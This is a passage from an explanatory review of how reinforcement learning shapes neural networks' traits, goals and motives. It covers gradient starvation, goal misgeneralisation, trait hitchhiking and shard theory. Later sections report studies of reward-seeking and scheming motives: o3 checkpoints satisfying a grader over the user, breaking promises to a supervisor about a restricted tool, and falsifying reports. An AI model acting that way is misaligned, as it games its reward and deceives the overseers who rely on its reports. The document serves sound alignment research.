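| Fails | Fails | The examples are too few, or the task is too hard for this design |
| Learns | Fails | Earlier training helps |

Supplied examples remove the disadvantage that rare actions have under the softmax update. Training on an example of action a raises its logit by η × (1 − pₐ), which is largest when the action is rare. For the settled robot, three supplied examples at a learning rate of 1 raise the workshop's probability from 1% to about 62%. The robot's separate logits have no plasticity to lose, and it lacked only data. A neural network whose last hidden layer had died could not learn from the same examples to choose the workshop only on Fridays.

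Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with the failed agent's memory and Moalla and colleagues' imitation task are both versions of this test. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) made a related comparison in language models that had trained on other data for a long time. Doubling the strength of the training signal for a new skill failed in all three attempts. Adding new pairs of attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use, worked within 200 to 500 steps for about 15% of the pairs. The old heads had become more fixed in what they attended to, and the delay in learning the skill grew as they became more fixed.

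Klein and colleagues describe another test, called plasticity injection, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged at first. Researchers freeze the old output layers, add a new trainable copy with random weights, and subtract a frozen duplicate of that copy:

output = old layers (frozen) + new layers (trainable) − duplicate of the new layers (frozen)

The last two terms cancel at first, so the agent makes the same choices as before and samples the same data. If it then improves substantially, lost plasticity was limiting its performance. An ordinary reset is a weaker test because it changes the agent's behaviour at once. Klein and colleagues note that some of a reset's benefit may come from better exploration.

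Language models complicate the test, because a network with random weights can't write answers at all. The natural comparison is the base model or an earlier saved version. Yue and colleagues ran half of such a test in their distillation experiment, which trained a base model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The other half would train the RL version on the same answers and compare how quickly the two learn. The RL version may start out giving those answers lower probability, so a slow start would not be enough to show a loss of plasticity, and the comparison should continue until both models stop improving.

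The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. Nikishin and colleagues' agents improved after resets because their memory held successful examples that the old networks couldn't use. In the key and hammer experiments, the models kept no memory of earlier attempts and had too few successes to learn from, so restarting them from the base model made failure more likely.

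## How an early cue or goal blocks a later one

A network can also fail to learn a useful feature that appears in every training example, even if the network's ability to learn is intact. This happens when another feature already gives the right answer. Training changes the weights in proportion to the error, so once one feature has made the error small, the others receive little further training.

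### Two signs of a dusty room

Suppose the cleaning robot learns to predict whether a room is dusty from two signs, muddy footprints and a faint film on the shelves. Both signs are always right, but the footprints are easier to see, so they have a strength of 3 and the film has a strength of 1. The network multiplies each sign's strength by an adjustable weight, adds the results to get a score, and turns the score into a probability. If p is the probability it gives to the right answer, one example changes each weight by

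learning rate × strength of the sign × (1 − p)

The updates to both signs' weights share the factor 1 − p, because the network has a single prediction error. When p rises from 50% to 99%, both weights change fifty times more slowly. The table shows how well the network predicts from the film alone after three kinds of training. Each row uses the same number of small updates with the film present, enough to raise p from 50% to 99% when the two signs are trained together.

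| Training | Probability of the right answer from the film alone |
|---|---|
| Film only | 90% |
| Footprints and film together from the start | 61% |
| Footprints first, until p is 99%, then both together | 52% |

In the second row, the footprints are a sign three times as strong and their weight grows three times as fast, so they supply nine tenths of the score. In the third row, almost no error is left by the time the film appears.

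This effect is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that features present in most examples slow the learning of features present in few. Frequency also helps an action under the softmax update, but the mechanism is different. Here the training examples are fixed, so a common feature reduces the shared error without producing more examples of itself.

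Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that, in two-way classification, this happens between two overlapping features of unequal strength when the network is so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights.

In another experiment, an ordinary small network learned to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the groups interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a vertical line could barely separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, penalties on large weights and a different optimiser made no difference.

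In another test, a network had to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, worse than guessing, while a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. Adding a penalty on large output scores when training on the coloured images raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The penalty keeps the network from becoming extremely confident from colour alone, so some error remains from which it can learn the shapes.

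The penalised network had still learned the colours. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. The penalty helped because the network also learned the shapes. But the researchers tuned the penalty on the test images, so 68.4% is probably more than a developer could expect without knowing how the data would change.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can help when the dominant feature remains reliable in new situations, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

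The severity of starvation depends on the training method and the data. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a small network trained with plain gradient steps relied heavily on a simple, unreliable feature, while one trained with the optimiser Adam made more use of the complex, reliable one. Adam did not help on Pezeshki and colleagues' two-dimensional data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in one two-layer network, a simple shortcut eventually suppresses the true feature, and that the shortcut always dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

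### Blocking in animals

Psychologists found a similar effect decades earlier. Maes, Boddez and colleagues describe the original experiment, published by Leon Kamin in 1969, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*. One group of animals first learned that a noise came before an electric shock. That group and a control group then received a noise and a light together, followed by the shock. When Kamin presented the light alone, the control group showed strong fear and the first group only weak fear. Both groups had experienced the same number of pairings of light and shock, but the first group's earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

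Kamin's explanation was that animals learn from surprise, and a shock that the noise already predicts is not surprising. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (maximum strength − total strength of all cues present)

Suppose the maximum is 1 and the two cues are equally noticeable. In the control group, the noise and the light both start at 0 and end at 0.5. If the noise starts at 0.95, the two cues have only 0.05 left to share, so the light ends at 0.025. An early cue can also block one that is easier to notice. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree in a season when the tree has no smell. Later the squirrel ignores the smell, although it is more noticeable than the shape.

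Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is in animals. Maes and colleagues failed to find it in fifteen experiments on rodents, including an exact replication of a published study, and suspect that journals have published mainly the successes. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that their choice of cues, repeated test trials and single control procedure may explain the failures. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* also found no blocking, and reports that newer theories predict little or none when the cues are alike, for example when both are visual.

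Animals might show blocking because they stop paying attention to a redundant cue, rather than because the cues share a prediction error. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, found blocking in crickets and evidence against the attention account. This dispute matters less for neural networks, because the shared error is part of their training rule.

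### One skill at a time

In the dusty-room example, a network that always gives the wrong answer learns fastest, because 1 − p is largest. Under the softmax update, the push on an action also depends on how often the agent takes it. If the right action earns 1 and the others 0, the push on the right action is proportional to p × (1 − p), so learning is slow when the agent takes that action almost never or almost always.

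Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, showed what happens when several skills of this kind share a network. Their simplest case has two situations and two actions. Suppose the robot earns 1 for sweeping the kitchen on Mondays and 1 for sweeping the workshop on Fridays, and nothing otherwise. Its network has one weight for each day and a shared weight that favours the kitchen on both days. Let m be the probability that it chooses correctly on Monday and f the probability that it does so on Friday. Writing M for m(1 − m) and F for f(1 − f), the equations are

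rate of change of m = 2M² − MF

rate of change of f = 2F² − MF

The term MF represents interference, because each success on Monday pushes the shared weight in the wrong direction for Friday. If m starts at 20% and f at 5%, m initially rises at a rate of 0.044 while f falls at 0.003. If we run the equations forward, m passes 50% after about 4 units of time, while f drops to about 0.8% before it recovers and takes about 150 units to reach 50%. Without the shared weight, f would have taken about 25 units.

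During the long wait, the robot's average reward plateaus at about half the maximum. Plateaus occur only when there is interference and the agent generates its own data. They vanished when Schaul and colleagues gave each situation its own weights, when the agent chose actions at random during training, and when they replaced RL with training on the correct actions. With eight situations, the agents typically learned a few skills together and then the rest one at a time. Each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. One likely reason is that interference during the earlier stages had made the remaining skills' success rates very low.

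Schaul and colleagues suspect that some plateaus in Atari games arise this way, but note that many deep RL agents show no plateaus, even on complex tasks. Dominance is also temporary here. The robot eventually learns its Friday skill because nothing else earns Friday's reward, whereas a network that has learned to use the footprints may never learn to use the film on the shelves.

### Training on one goal after another

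The same competition could affect the goals an agent pursues. As in Geodesic's model of motives, a proxy goal may earn as much reward in training as the intended one and lead to different behaviour only in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's earlier goals affect its later ones. The agents saw images of 8-by-8-cell mazes and moved through them to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. The maze changed with each attempt, so the agents had to learn to navigate rather than memorise a route.

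Brown and Young trained one agent on each of twelve objects (three colours and four shapes) for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, including the original twelve. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in some of their training mazes.

To find out what the agents pursued, the researchers put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had pursued as a goal. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

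Four patterns stood out:

- **Some features mattered more than others.** Shape usually counted for more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
- **Old goals persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.
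- **A shared feature blocked a new one.** Agents that had already learned to pursue another red object came to value red more, and crosses much less, than agents trained only on the red cross.
- **Order mattered when goals shared a feature.** Crosses were often worth much less to an agent if the cross came second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the two goals had nothing in common.

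The training curves support blocking as the explanation. Reward usually fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some runs it did not fall, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal. An agent that already heads for red objects reaches the red cross from the start, so it can get the reward without learning about crosses. The quick recoveries also suggest that dormant units and other losses of plasticity were not the main cause.

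### Predicting the agent's choices

Brown and Young built a simple model of how these preferences form. Each object has a value v, the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape, and an agent alone with the object pursues it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 with the fitted numbers, which gives a probability of 81%. Stronger features get more of this increase. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls.

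We can use the fitted numbers to calculate how often an agent should choose a red cross over a diamond. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent reaches neither.

| Goals in training | Red cross over red diamond | Red cross over blue diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 91% | 96% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 74% | 57% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 39% | 86% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 73% | 96% |

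In the last two rows, the agent favours its first goal over the one it trained on most recently. Training on the second goal raises the value of red, which also makes the first goal more attractive. The first goal no longer appears in the mazes, so the agent never learns that it has stopped giving reward. These preferences are predicted by the model rather than measured. The model correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 79% of similar comparisons across all agents.

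Brown and Young compared versions of the model to see how much an agent's history mattered. The error in the table measures the distance between predicted and actual choices.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Uses only the most recent goal | 0.204 |
| Uses all goals but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Uses all goals in order | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

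Leaving out the earlier goal made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the goals hardly changed them. On average, an agent's preferences depended far more on which goals it had trained on than on their order. But the average includes many agents for which order should matter little, such as those with only one goal or with two unrelated ones. Brown and Young also acknowledge that their model may not fully capture order effects. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two, including order helped a little more, reducing the error from 0.202 to 0.185.

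The study is also limited because Brown and Young trained each agent once, used one network design, and stopped after two goals. They suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals.

A worthless object in the maze gives the agent a reason to tell goals apart, and in the model it lowers the value of that object's features. If the worthless object were the old goal, training would work against the old preference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly concentrates training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In theory this prevents goal misgeneralisation, but in simple grid worlds it reduced the problem without always eliminating it.

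### Goals and perceptual cues

The experiments on coloured digits, and on noise and light, are about cues, not goals. Each has several cues that predict one outcome, and the learner comes to rely on only some of them. A robot that ignores the film on the shelves is still only trying to predict dust. Schaul and colleagues' agents learned separate skills, but each skill was correct in its own situation, so the skills never gave the agent conflicting goals.

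Brown and Young's mazes come closer to testing goals, because the agents reached the objects they preferred in mazes they had never seen. But competition between cues also explains part of their result. While an agent trains on a red cross, colour and shape both identify the only object worth reaching, so its preference for one of them appears only when a test separates the two.

The agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross gives better evidence about goals because the two objects share no features. It learned to pursue the cross and kept pursuing the diamond. The old goal blocked new learning only when it already led the agent to the new reward.

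Even then, an agent that is indifferent to crosses may have a network that doesn't distinguish them from diamonds, or one that does without the difference affecting where the agent goes. *The Rich and the Simple* separates these possibilities for classifiers by retraining the network to report a particular feature and measuring how well it does. In the maze agents, one could freeze everything except the last layer and train that layer to name the shape. If it learned this easily, the network already distinguished crosses from diamonds, and the earlier goal would have blocked a preference for crosses rather than the ability to recognize them.

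## How traits and motives spread during training

The maze agents' preferences for colours and shapes affected thousands of different routes. Language models also have traits that affect many different answers. For example, a model can double-check its result in answers that have hardly a sentence in common. Training acts on individual answers, so to track a trait we have to add up what happens to all the answers that have it.

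### The growth rate of a trait

Under the natural policy gradient, the probability of each answer changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, as in the replicator equation. Let sₐ be 1 if answer a has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency is the sum of pₐ × sₐ, so

rate of change of the trait's frequency = Σ pₐ × Aₐ × sₐ = Cov(A, s)

The last step holds because the probability-weighted advantages sum to zero. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait get more reward than average, whatever the reason.

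For a yes-or-no trait with frequency p, the covariance simplifies to

p × (1 − p) × gap

where the gap is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it. Suppose a model double-checks 20% of its answers when it adds the numbers from 1 to 100. Those answers are right 90% of the time and the others 70% of the time. Double-checking then grows at an initial rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 3.2 percentage points per unit of time.

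The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for a trait at 50% and 0.0099 for a trait at 1%, so with the same gap the rare trait grows about 25 times more slowly, but its growth speeds up as it spreads. Its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a constant rate equal to the gap, as they do for single actions under the natural gradient.

The ordinary softmax update replaces A in the covariance with pₐ × Aₐ, so a trait grows faster if it is concentrated in a few common answers. For the same A, the logit of a single answer with a probability of 20% rises a hundred times as fast as the logit of each of a hundred answers at 0.2%. In a language model, answers share the same weights, so reinforcing one answer in which the model double-checks its work usually strengthens others like it. Without shared weights, almost every trait would grow very slowly, because a long answer hardly ever appears twice.

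### Traits that the reward never mentions

A more general formula works for any update, including those that fit neither gradient exactly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare a model before and after a training step. For each answer, ω is its new probability divided by its old one, and Δs is any change in the answer's own trait score. Then

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

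with the covariance and the average both taken over the old probabilities. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population's average characteristics. For a small natural-gradient step with learning rate η, ω is about 1 + η × A, so the first term becomes η times the covariance above.

Suppose again that 20% of answers include a double-check. If one update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely, the average ω is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1, as it must be. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of answers with the trait rises from 20% to 24%.

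Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. Transmission is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission may not be zero for a trait inside the network, such as the strength of a pattern of activity, because an update can change the network's activity on the same text.

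Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward function doesn't explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common. They compare this to an experiment in breeding silver foxes that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, spotted coats and curled tails.

A language model's habit of apologising could change in the same way. Suppose the model pairs off the numbers in 60% of its answers and writes a program in the other 40%. Pairing is right 90% of the time and the program 60%. The model opens with an apology in 10% of the pairing answers and 30% of the program answers, which is 18% of all answers. Apologising has no effect on whether an answer is right, but answers with an apology are right 70% of the time and the others about 80%, because most apologies accompany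 the weaker method. Apologies therefore start to decline by about 1.4 percentage points per unit of time.

The link between the two traits limits the effect. If pairing took over completely, 10% of answers would still open with an apology, and selection between methods could not reduce that share further.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the Price equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality score determined an answer's chance of reward. A separate trait correlated with quality but was not part of the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

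In a second test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt also contained a suggestion from "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then measured how much more often the trained model picked a given wrong option when the prompt suggested it.

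| How often the suggestion was right in training | Effect of a wrong suggestion after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | Near zero |
| 10% or 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every one |

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so these models had nothing to gain from following it. A suggestion that is right half the time is twice as good as a guess, so copying it was a way to earn reward. The apology was not, although both behaviours fit the definition of a hitchhiker. Like the network that learned to find dust from footprints, the copying models relied on an easy cue that was good enough in training, and they answered incorrectly when the suggestions were wrong.

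The estimates from the Price equation ended within 0.033 of the measured effect, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. A third test tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model while it trained on GSM8K. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, which made transmission zero. Features that correlated with reward before training generally became stronger, and features that correlated with failure became weaker. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

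This close match is expected, because the Price equation is an identity that holds for every update. The tests show that a moderate number of sampled answers is enough to estimate its terms. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. Forecasting would require predicting how the gap itself will change. The internal features levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy continued to improve.

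One proposal is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that shows an unwanted trait. For a yes-or-no trait, this lowers the average reward of answers with the trait by exactly λ relative to answers without it. A trait whose answers score 0.1 higher on average would therefore stop spreading at a penalty of just over 0.1. But the developer must be able to recognise the trait, which is much harder for a motive than for an apology.

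### Motives as traits

The behavioural selection model applies the same reasoning to motives. A motive here is a summary that helps predict what a network will do, and the term doesn't imply that the network has anything like a felt desire. A motive's final frequency depends on how much reinforcement the behaviour it produces earns, which corresponds to the gap in the trait formula, and on how common the motive was at the start, which corresponds to p.

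Suppose a model writes code and earns a reward of 1 whenever the code passes the tests. Its motive might be to help the user, to score well with the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward), or to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other aim later. If the tests are accurate, all three motives lead to the same code and the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit the training process as well as possible. When motives earn equal reward, the outcome depends on how common each one was at the start and on chance, as in Geodesic's model of aligned and misaligned patterns of thought.

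A flawed grader can make one motive earn more reward than another. Suppose the tests reward the wrong code on 5% of tasks, and only a model that tries to satisfy the grader writes that code. That motive earns 0.05 more on average. Under the natural gradient, its share would grow from 1% to 50% in about 92 units of time.

The reward gap can also favour the better motive. Geodesic point out that a scheming model, which behaves well only to hide its real aims, has some chance of giving itself away during training. Suppose the scheming motive earns an average reward of 0.95 and the honest one earns 1. Even if the scheming motive starts nine times as common, the honest one catches up after (ln 9)/0.05, or about 44 units. This argument weakens as the schemer makes fewer mistakes.

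If a motive never influences any sampled answer, its frequency is zero and so is the covariance. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration during training determines which motives the reward function evaluates. A developer could therefore influence the result by changing what the model tries, without changing the reward.

Reward can strengthen the motive behind a behaviour, and it also makes the model better at the behaviour. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) argues that people should distinguish these effects and be humble about predicting what happens when training targets motives. A motive that is strengthened but leads to poor work may soon decline, and one that is unhelpful at first may become more helpful with practice.

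### Why varied training can lift a rare motive

*Physics of RL*, a post that sets out a toy model of reward-seeking, includes both effects. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on it, or as guided by a local habit that works on that kind of task. Let z be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, x their success rate and y the success rate of the others. For one environment (a type of training task), the dynamics can be written as

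rate of change of z = z(1 − z) × (x − y)

rate of change of x = α × z × x(1 − x)

rate of change of y = β × (1 − z) × y(1 − y)

The first line is the trait formula, with x − y as the gap, which the post calls the skill gap. The learnabilities α and β set how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice. The model gets more practice at the kind of attempt it makes more often, so rich-get-richer dynamics return through skill even though the first line follows the replicator equation. If both kinds start out equally successful and equally learnable, and 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, the local habit initially improves 99 times as fast.

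Reward-seeking can win out over a local habit in a single environment in two ways. It can start with a higher success rate and spread before the habit catches up, or start at the same rate and improve much faster. Both can eventually reach a success rate of 100%, so the gap between them doesn't last forever.

When a model trains in several environments and starts reasoning about the grader more often in one, it also does so somewhat more often in similar ones. Skills can transfer too, but reasoning about reward applies wherever there is a reward, whereas a habit that suits one environment may be useless in the next.

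A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.3 more than local habits until an environment has had 10 units of training, after which both earn the same. During those 10 units, each unit raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by 0.3 in that environment and by 0.03 in every other. The table shows the result of dividing 200 units of training equally among the environments.

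| Environments | Units in each | Rise in log-odds | Final share, starting at 1% | Final share, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.0 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 40 | 4.2 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 8.7 | 98% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 | 6.3 | 84% | 5% |

With one environment, the last 190 units of training don't increase reward-seeking because the local habit has already caught up. With 20, training in each of the other environments increases reward-seeking slightly. With 200, each environment gets so little training that no local habit has caught up yet, so more training would increase reward-seeking further.

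*Physics of RL* trains until the dynamics settle rather than for a fixed budget. It finds that enough extra environments can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplies the number of environments required by roughly the same factor. The result also held in simulations where the environments differed in similarity, learnability and starting skill, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills.

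Other strategies besides reward-seeking also work across environments. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic generalises well. Careful reading and a wish to do what the user asked are also useful almost everywhere. If the graders are accurate, a wish to help would earn as much reward as reward-seeking and could benefit just as much from varied environments. The argument that reward-seeking will spread more than other general motives therefore depends on it having some advantage over them, which might come from flawed graders or faster learning. OpenAI found some evidence that good traits transfer too, since RL on a set of beneficial traits improved a model's alignment more broadly.

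The same commenter also objected that the toy model ignores the effort of reasoning about reward. If this reasoning works only when the model being trained already has the local skill, it takes effort without improving success, and training should favour developing the skill directly. *Physics of RL* lists further weaknesses, including the toy model's assumptions that practice at one kind of attempt never helps the other and that every attempt falls into one of two classes. It proposes testing the toy model by giving language models a known skill gap and a raised starting frequency, training them on one environment or many, and comparing the resulting curves with the equations.

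Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause, and to provide a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

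### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. In one test, they asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4.

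Examples like this are suggestive but hard to count reliably. A model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and what it writes doesn't always match what it does. The researchers therefore define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a good way to measure this, because capable models may recognise the test. When the grader's stated preference conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

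Fine-tuning on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The documents describe a world in which the new beliefs are true but never describe how AI models respond, so the model can't simply copy a described behaviour.

A first version, with one authority at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When documents said that European law preferred a certain style of code, the model concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style. To prevent this, they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f while another authority, D, wants the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

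grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants it and D does not − rate of f when D wants it and the grader does not

For example, f might be building a Python list in one compact expression instead of a loop. If a model follows its grader, the first copy uses the compact form more than the second, so the gap is positive. If it follows D, the gap is negative, and if it ignores both, the gap is about zero.

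Across three such coding styles and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The size of the trend varied between tasks.

One test of honesty requires the model to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, even though it needs that tool to finish the task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

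| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Documents saying that the grader rewards task completion hardly changed the late checkpoint's behaviour, because it already broke the promise about as often before reading them. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a test where the model had to falsify reports to avoid negative consequences.

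They also checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right authority each time. A version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points on the list style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of another model, Kimi K2.5, whose training had instilled cheating less strongly, changed far less.

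### What the grader gap reveals about motive

The grader gap is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what the late checkpoints do. It can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish the two. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because a model that sought approval only as a means would have no reason to continue, while one that valued approval itself might still try to score highly. One could test this by making a model believe that the grader still scores answers but that nobody uses the scores.

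The gap might also have grown because late checkpoints are better at applying facts from the invented documents to their work. If the grader's wishes always influenced the model slightly more than those of the other authorities, this improvement would widen the grader gaps and leave the gaps between the other authorities near zero, so the flat gaps don't rule this explanation out. Researchers could test it by training unrelated facts into the early and late checkpoints and comparing how strongly those facts affect their work.

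Even if the motive did grow, the experiment doesn't show that it spread through a covariance with reward. Showing that would require measuring, during the run, how much more reward the reward-seeking answers earned than other answers. Internal measurements can be used to look for motives that the text doesn't reveal. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished between environments it could exploit and those it couldn't. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Thinking about the grader evidently helped this model earn reward, so its covariance with reward was probably positive.

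The trend may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. The models differ in size, earlier training and the RL they received, so the amount or variety of RL is only one possible reason for the different results.

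## Whether one value would come to dominate a learned agent

If reward-seeking or another motive spread to every kind of task, it could steer nearly everything an agent does. Whether it would displace the agent's other values depends on how reinforcement builds values, which shard theory tries to explain.

### How shard theory explains values

According to CHAI, Turner and Pope based their account of human values on reinforcement learning and on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own input. An overview called *Shard Theory* applies the theory to any agent that runs on a neural network, and explains it with a baby and a lollipop:

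1. The baby's computations start out random, so it moves almost at random, and by luck a lollipop ends up on its tongue.
2. The sugar sets off a hardwired reward circuit. The circuit is too simple to work out what led to the lollipop, so it strengthens everything that was recently active. A plausible rule would be to strengthen whatever ran in the last 30 seconds but not just before that.
3. The strengthened computations fire more readily when similar cues return, such as a red disc in the middle of the baby's view. If they lead to another lollipop, they gain again.
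4. Computations join into chains. If loud crying once brought a lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

A crude rule like this also strengthens random twitches, but twitches don't reliably lead to lollipops, so they should remain minor tics. Any computation that brings in a little extra reward keeps some influence. *Shard Theory* therefore predicts that a simple agent will pick up many rough stand-ins for reward. It contrasts this with the view that training gives the agent a single stand-in, chosen more or less at random.

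The overview treats large shards in more capable agents as parties to a negotiation. A student who dislikes their own egotism might turn down a top law school because success there would make them more egotistical. The student's current values make them less likely to enter a situation that would strengthen a different value. The overview similarly explains why most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would be intensely rewarding.

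The theory has several weaknesses. People get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward. *Shard Theory* says it has no good account of this, because a hardwired circuit can't use a person's improved understanding. Twin studies also find that some attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable, though defenders reply that genes could act indirectly, by tuning how the brain learns. The theory also implies that a person's shards depend on their whole reinforcement history, so almost any set of values is compatible with it unless someone knows that history in detail. The overview gives the research programme less than an even chance of success.

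The 30-second rule is also specific to brains, and policy gradient methods assign credit much more precisely. But in both, reward strengthens whatever led to it.

### The argument for dominance

The theory itself predicts many values, but its account of reinforcement also suggests how one value could take over:

1. When the agent earns a reward, the values that were active get the credit.
2. Credit makes a value more active, so it gets more credit in future.
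3. Influence is exclusive, so what one value gains, the others lose.
4. Gains in one situation carry over to others.

If all four premises hold without exception, a value with an early lead should keep extending that lead until it steers the agent in every situation, but each premise is only partly true.

### Which values get the credit

We can write down a simple network in which values push on actions. Let w be a value's weight and b(a) be how strongly the value favours action a. Each action's logit is the sum of w × b(a) over all the values. When the agent takes action a with advantage A, a policy gradient step with learning rate η changes the value's weight by

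η × A × [b(a) − average b]

where the average weights each action by its probability. A value gains from a rewarded action only if it favoured that action more than it favours the policy's usual mix.

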